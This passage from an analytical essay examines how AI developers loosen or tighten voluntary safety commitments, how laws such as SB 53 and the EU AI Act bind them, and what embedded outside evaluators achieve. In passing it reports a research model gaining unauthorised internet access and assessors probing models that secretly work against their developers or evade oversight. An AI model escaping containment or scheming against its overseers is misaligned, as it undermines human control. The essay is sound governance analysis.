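The company's reason for the change also matters. If it says that its engineers could not carry out a test the rule required, it is making a claim about the rule that others can check. The company may also be right that its competitors have no such rule, but that doesn't show whether the rule is good or bad.

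The timing of a revision can reveal its motive. The hiring company's managers, for example, lowered their minimum impact ratio a week before launching a model that would have failed the old one. The change would have been easier to trust if they had made it a year earlier, when no model was about to fail, or if they had cited evidence, such as a study showing that the old threshold blocked models that treated applicants fairly.

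### Google's ban on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drone footage. The principles listed "AI applications we will not pursue". These included technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*), and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (The Star, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*).

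On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Its principles therefore no longer require a team to refuse if an army asks it to write software for a weapon. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. The promise of oversight adds little, because the 2018 text had already promised human control.

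Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI, according to Fortune (2025), and argued that democracies should lead. When a reporter asked about the dropped promises, a Google spokesperson referred to the same post, but the promises did not appear in it, according to an AFP story in Fortune (2025). Senator Markey's office wrote to Google that the closest the post came to mentioning them was a vague commitment to pursue AI responsibly.

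This is a clear loosening, and Google cited no evidence about how the ban had worked. A ban on weapons is fairly easy to follow, and Google did not claim otherwise. It argued that democracies need companies like Google to work with them. Someone can accept that argument, but it isn't a lesson from applying the rule. The timing doesn't suggest such a lesson either, because the ban had applied since the day Google published it. Mittelstadt's point about reputation implied that a company would keep an expensive promise while people were watching and weaken it later, and Google kept this one for more than six years.

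### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the framework set up a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff. It also barred the company from releasing a model whose risk was still "high" even with safeguards, and from developing a model further if its risk was still "critical" with them.

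The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from what a model can do rather than from the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, so the standard depends largely on what they consider sufficient. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

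The same revision tightened the rules on evidence. OpenAI now has to write Safeguards Reports on how it designs its protections and checks that they work. The advisory group reviews the reports before a launch. OpenAI called the framework "a living document" and promised to keep publishing its findings with each major release.

The revision also loosened two rules. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's risks and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. It added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

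These conditions make the clause better than an unannounced exception made before a launch. But if every developer adopted it, one careless release would allow all the others to relax their safeguards. The clause also depends on a claim about the market and doesn't address whether the safeguards are too strict.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including the practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document mainly covers released models, but in some cases it also covers models used internally that might get around human oversight.

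The largest tightening came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes the changes it made. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

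The 2025 framework had required safeguards during development only for models with critical capability, so a company that fully complied with it would have had to do much more to meet the revised version. OpenAI's reason for the change concerned its own systems, not its competitors', and the incident was evidence that the earlier protections had failed. Companies should revise their rules in response to such evidence, though it would have been better to find the weakness before a model did.

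### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy most often and kept the fullest public log. The first version, in September 2023, set levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's update page show that revisions have both tightened and loosened the policy.

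| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | New threshold for models that speed up AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Up to six months between full tests, instead of three; a model able to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
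| 2.2 (May 2025) | None | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk reports every three to six months; outside review of some of them; published safety goals | No unconditional promise to pause |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | A trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None |

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's rules mostly clarified the text, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The company had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026.

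#### The missed deadline of 2024

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted that it had fallen short of its own rules in a few cases. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic (2026) judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

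Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to test often instead of testing well. The missing techniques give this explanation some support, since hurried teams leave things out. But Anthropic extended its own deadline by three months after missing it by three days, and it also judged for itself how much the delay mattered. An outside reviewer might have suggested a four-month interval and more staff instead.

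#### The change of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more capable models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Later that month, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people misusing a model, and that only a few employees could steal one. That may be right, but Anthropic offered no test results to support it, and made the change just before the stricter wording would have applied. Of Anthropic's revisions, this one looks most like the hiring managers' last-minute change.

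#### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most dangerous capabilities, the industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when its protections are weaker than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk of catastrophe.

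Neither situation is likely to arise often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead will be rare. One careless competitor is enough to rule out the other situation.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but they often didn't. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It also cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Finally, governments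 had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

This is much better evidence than Google offered, but it doesn't all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests, or to apply safeguards when in doubt, as Anthropic said it had done, but not to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic justified dropping the promise by arguing that if a careful developer paused while competitors went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

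Anthropic also considered the easier option of defining the higher safety levels loosely enough that it could meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. In a critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" to hold back models. But he thought breaking the commitments openly was more honest than breaking them silently later.

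#### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy shortly before its highest thresholds applied. Two weeks before the rewrite, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research. On November 10, 2026, it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the February text defines as two years of progress in one. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

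The older policy required safeguards at a similar threshold. If it had still applied, Anthropic would probably have had to show that those safeguards were in place or stop. Under the February text, crossing the threshold leads to an outside review if Anthropic leaves important information out of the public risk report, but not necessarily to a pause.

Yet on November 30 Anthropic announced a delay that the February text does not seem to require. News reports differed on what it had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the first stage of training the next model. That would postpone the next model's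 release but would not by itself stop Anthropic from releasing models it had already trained.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

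Critics questioned whether the step was big enough and whether it was a real change. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time for an agreement with China. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would use its computers for the next stage anyway. Outside assessors with access to the company could check this.

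The delay still counts against the most pessimistic reading of the February rewrite. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it did, at least briefly. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have minded, though Anthropic could not have counted on that. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. Amodei (2026) described the company's recent actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time", so for now it is acting more strictly than its rules require.

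### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare such revisions. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from the United States, China and Europe on 37 indicators, using evidence the institute's staff had gathered. Anthropic came first with a C+. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C- for its plans to keep advanced AI under human control.

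The index found that four companies had weakened earlier promises to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs depend on competitors, while Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs. The reviewers also dismissed the companies' recent calls for a coordinated pause, because nobody was willing to move first and the companies had not agreed on what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

The institute campaigns on this issue. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan that only binding standards for everyone could work. This is a reason to be careful with the grades, which depend on what the institute chose to measure. The finding about pauses is easier to trust because anyone can compare the texts, and for Anthropic it is broadly right. But Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, told Krishan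 that Anthropic would now consider such pauses only if its competitors did the same, which leaves out Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

The panel also found that none of the nine companies runs trials with people to measure whether its models make real-world harm easier. Anthropic's account of the laboratory trial it supported suggests that this finding is too harsh, unless the panel counted only trials that companies run themselves. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) summarised the index by saying that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The word "quietly" fits Google's post on weapons but not Anthropic's rewrite.

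The index also found a general loosening on military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved from banning military uses to working with armed forces or defence companies. Anthropic kept limits against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. Supporters of enforcement would not expect a company to give up a contract to keep its own rule.

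Narrow rules like these limits can also leave a lot out. *The Washington Post* had reported a possible link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person made the final decision. Nong objected that the limits cover types of use and not results, so a system could contribute to a terrible mistake without anyone breaking a rule.

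### Safety without the word "ethics"

Companies can also change which subjects their rules cover. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of its 424 web articles (3.8%) used any form of the word "ethic", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics".

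| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 37 | 40 |

These are totals, so they would rise if OpenAI published more. The imbalance already existed in 2019, when OpenAI mentioned safety about 60 times as often as ethics, and the ratio was about 98 to 1 in 2024. The word "ethics" was more common in its research, where 31 of 180 publications used it.

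The study concludes that OpenAI's public language is dominated by safety and risk and doesn't draw on the ethics frameworks of academics and campaigners. The counts alone can't show that OpenAI ignores the debates behind those frameworks. A company can discuss discrimination, privacy or the protection of children under the heading of safety, and OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", although only seven used "ethics" in the text. Ali and colleagues also found that some ethics workers deliberately avoid the word. The counts don't fit well with a charge of ethics washing in the narrow sense either, because a company that rarely uses the word "ethics" gains little reputation from it, though it could gain one by talking about "safety" instead.

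A company may leave a subject out of its rules or just describe it in different words. To find out which, a researcher would have to search for the subject itself and then check whether the company had promised to do anything about it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks provide part of the answer. They deal with catastrophic or other very severe harms, so neither helps a rejected job applicant. Anthropic states that it handles other concerns elsewhere, for example in its usage policy, and OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025. A narrow framework may be easier to enforce, but the companies have written their most detailed thresholds and procedures for only some of the harms that ethics guidelines discuss.

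OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites the ISO standard for AI management systems, NIST's framework and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. OpenAI therefore seems to do some comparative review, mostly of texts about managing risk. To find out whether it had considered the wider debates, a reader would need a record of what it had read and rejected, which the hiring company's reviewers would keep.

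### Learning from a rule or fitting it to conduct

A company that loosens a rule may have learned that nobody could follow it, or may be adjusting the rule to fit what it already does or wants to do. Both reasons can lead to the same wording, so it helps to look at what else the company changes. If it has learned that a rule doesn't work, it should loosen the rule only as far as the evidence supports and look for another way to achieve the rule's purpose. It should also sometimes find that a rule was too weak.

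OpenAI's changes after its training pause are an example of such a discovery. Anthropic's policy also seems to have made a difference when it was strict. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because it had to meet its own standard before releasing more capable models. This is the company's own account, but outsiders can test the filters. If a voluntary rule can lead to a safeguard like this, dropping a strict rule has a downside even when the company has good reasons.

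Google's revision fits the other reading better, because the company cited no difficulty in following the ban and offered no other way to achieve the ban's purpose. Anthropic's rewrite falls in between. The company replaced its promise to pause with risk reports, outside reviews and public goals, which make its decisions easier to judge but leave it free to go ahead. It also promised to try not to lower those goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

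All three companies referred to competitors when they loosened their most important promises. They were in a similar position to the two rival companies deciding whether to run a safety test. This supports the view that voluntary rules need enforcement. Anthropic largely agrees, since it recommends that outside bodies judge every leading developer's case for safety. Until that happens, the index's reviewers want each company to promise a pause that doesn't depend on anyone else, but Anthropic thinks that keeping such a promise could hand the lead to less careful developers.

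Whoever is right about that, the companies could make their motives easier to judge by announcing changes earlier. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the trust. But the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If companies had to give six months' notice before loosening a rule, as in the hiring company's example, one that had learned a rule was unworkable in the long run could usually wait, but one that needed an exception for its next model could not. With that much notice, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite would have taken effect in late August, more than two months before the company declared its threshold met. The May 2025 change would have come too late, and Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter standard first or hold the model back.

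## Do laws and outside assessors narrow the gap?

A company that promised six months' notice before loosening a safety rule could drop that promise as easily as any other. Legislators could hold the company to its word without writing the safety rules themselves, by requiring it to follow whatever it has published. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, works largely this way. It was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

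### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it defines a dangerous capability, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the company can choose its own but has to explain them.

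The company must then "implement" and "comply with" its framework, which turns a voluntary text into a duty. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company skips the test for one launch. Before 2026, that would have been a broken promise. Now the state's Attorney General, and nobody else, could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

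The law also requires the company to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The company may decide that nothing needs to change, but it can't leave the framework unreviewed for years, as the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence could with its guidelines. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law doesn't require the justification to include evidence, and nobody has to approve the change. If SB 53 covered the hiring company, its managers could lower their threshold, launch the next day and publish their justification weeks later.

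A company can also keep its legal framework separate from its voluntary one, so the duty to comply doesn't automatically cover everything the company has promised. Anthropic separated them in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A broader clause in SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

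Under the law, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This definition excludes unfair hiring, invasions of privacy and most of what worried the ethics workers in earlier interviews. The law does, however, give some employees the protection that those workers lacked. If staff who work on the gravest risks report a violation to the authorities, the company may not punish them for it. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

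There is little evidence yet of how California enforces the law. *Fortune* reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul frameworks, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with a high ability to hack. OpenAI answered that it had complied, because those safeguards were only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. Ambiguous wording in a framework also makes the legal duty to follow it unclear. California's emergency office must publish its first annual summary of safety incidents in 2027, so the public can't yet see what companies have reported under the law.

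### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposed amendments as a complete rewrite of the bill, though legislators won back some of what she had cut. The final version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

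The main difference is that the state's financial regulator runs it. The regulator gets broad power to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It could in time use that power to tell companies what a framework has to contain, without a new law.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't explain in detail how, so the European Commission had experts write a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, and one that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed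 only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories to that chapter must write a safety framework, follow it and give the Commission a copy.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Yes for general-purpose models |
| Must developers follow their own framework? | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | Yes, if they signed the safety chapter |
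| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $10 billion in turnover would risk a penalty of up to $300 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million for a single violation in California. In the earlier example of two rival companies, each earned $1 million more by skipping a safety test. Even if a regulator caught every violation and always imposed California's maximum, the companies would only break even. The European penalty would change their decision, but the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026.

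The Act classes hiring software as high-risk, and its makers originally had to meet rules on data quality, documentation and human oversight from August 2026. These rules would help a rejected job applicant, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

American state laws face a different threat, from the federal government. President Trump issued an executive order in late 2025 aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and by its own terms SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

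### Broken promises as deception

Older laws can also make a voluntary promise binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against businesses that deceive their customers. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie.

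The FTC has used this power mostly on privacy. Few American companies had to publish a privacy policy in the 1990s, but if a company published one, the agency treated it as a promise. In 2014 it brought a case against Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would disappear when recipients could easily save them. It has applied the same reasoning to AI. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" but had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer.

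The hiring company could get into similar trouble if its website told employers that it tests every model for bias when it had tested only four of twelve. The claim "We treat all applicants fairly" would be much harder to challenge, since a court would first have to decide what the company had promised. Deception law therefore suits voluntary commitments better than principles. In this case it also protects the employer, who read the website, rather than the applicant, who probably didn't. And the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking the order that follows it.

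A company can avoid all of this by promising less, but SB 53 still requires a large developer to publish something on each of the ten topics.

### How companies respond to outside findings

All these laws depend on someone noticing when a company doesn't comply. Regulators have few people who can evaluate a frontier model, so universities, government institutes and non-profits have done much of the work. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines what companies do when these outside assessors find a problem.

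Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from between March 2023 and August 2026 and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They kept the 211 that concerned an identifiable model or developer and reported a problem that might be a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

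They then looked for a public response to each of the 179. A response counted only if the company had taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had publicly credited the finding as the reason. They found no adequate response to 154, or 86%. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in policy documents, a slightly higher share than companies responded to, but only one of those cases led to binding action.

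The 86% figure counts a developer as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or without naming the people who found it, so it doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the problems. Security teams often have good reason to keep quiet, because describing a fix can help attackers find a way around it. The sample also contains only published findings, so it may leave out problems that companies fixed after an assessor warned them before launch.

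The study does measure well whether outsiders can tell that a warning had any effect, and mostly they can't. An AI evaluator can publish a serious finding and never learn what was done about it. Casper and his colleagues contrast this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal procedures for demanding a response and checking repairs.

### Assessors inside the companies

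In autumn 2026 two companies let assessors work on their premises. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks.

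OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower job. Apollo is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role seems closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

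Three of these arrangements show how much the terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the conditions at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and staff | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
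| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redactions | Set categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing based only on talks with staff, unless OpenAI confirms it | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

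All three may tell readers how the redactions affected their work. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal models, because Transluce will be able to study at least one of them. A company can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them.

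Transluce also says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He is glad the pilots exist but thinks they fall short of that pledge. That seems right, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to broaden the access in early 2027.

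### A corrected risk report

METR's work at Anthropic provides one good test of what an outsider can correct. Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its policy.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the company exceeded that figure. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the indicators implied 1.97. A reader of the public sentence would have thought the company was well below two, when it was very close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that summer's models was low, but thought that those models might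 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the question for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and taken no payment. METR's estimate was also about two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The correction therefore concerned how confidently Anthropic had told the public that it was below the line, more than the number itself.

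Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. This looks like a response, but the company didn't base the announcement on METR's findings, nor did it credit METR when it delayed its next training run at the end of the month. Casper and his colleagues would probably count neither step as a documented response. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, wrote to a UK parliamentary committee that the company "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions. She mentioned no correction to the August report in her letter.

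An earlier review had a more visible effect on the text. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not contain enough evidence for its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, the report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Assessors can evidently improve what a company writes about itself, but it is much harder to show that they have made a company build or release anything differently.

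### Paperwork

Scepticism about legal remedies predates AI. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but did not specify how to comply. *Working Law* (2016) describes how many employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and how judges came to accept these as signs of fairness without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. It resembles the decoupling of means from ends, except that the courts help to make the procedure count as success.

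SB 53 could have the same problem. It requires frameworks, yearly reviews and reports at each launch, and a busy official may treat a complete set of documents as proof of safety.

Later evidence on those equal-opportunity programmes is more encouraging. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Employers that made specific people responsible for the results had larger gains in the share of women and Black people in management than those that relied on training. So a procedure that begins as a symbol can still work if someone is responsible for the results. SB 53 leaves each company to decide who that is. Its whistleblower rules may matter more than the reports, since employees are the people most likely to know when a carefully worded report is untrue.

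### Weak rules

A harder objection to answer is that a duty to follow one's own rules rewards a company for having weak ones. A developer that skips outside tests can break the law only if it promised to have them. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment, but seems to leave it free to do very little.

Before the legal deadlines of 2026, several companies weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI cited competitors when they did so, which makes it hard to attribute the changes to the law.

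Legislators can answer the objection by setting a minimum. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own rules allowed. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as its milder successor. The milder approach lets regulators compare companies' published frameworks before setting thresholds, which is useful because nobody yet knows where many of them should be. This is a good reason to start with companies' own rules, but it becomes a poor reason to leave those rules alone once regulators can make the comparison.

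### Access by permission

Assessors can inspect only what a company lets them see. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to refuse the audit. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

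The criticism about authority is the strongest. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Those terms let Anthropic redact more than the fixed categories in the October announcement would, so the better October terms have not yet been tested in a major report. When the parliamentary committee asked about the missing material, White refused to supply it and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

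METR publicly contradicted its host on a question that mattered to investors, which weakens the charge about closeness. It also disclosed the redactions, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust. Anthropic used to have more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let the company veto publication, although it did not do so.

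Assessors generally accept that their position needs strengthening. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in real decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that companies should have to fix the deficiencies assessors find.

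A law could supply part of this. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions, and they can read confidential records without publishing them. A regulator with similar access to AI developers' records could have read what Anthropic removed from METR's report and judged whether competitors would have gained from it.
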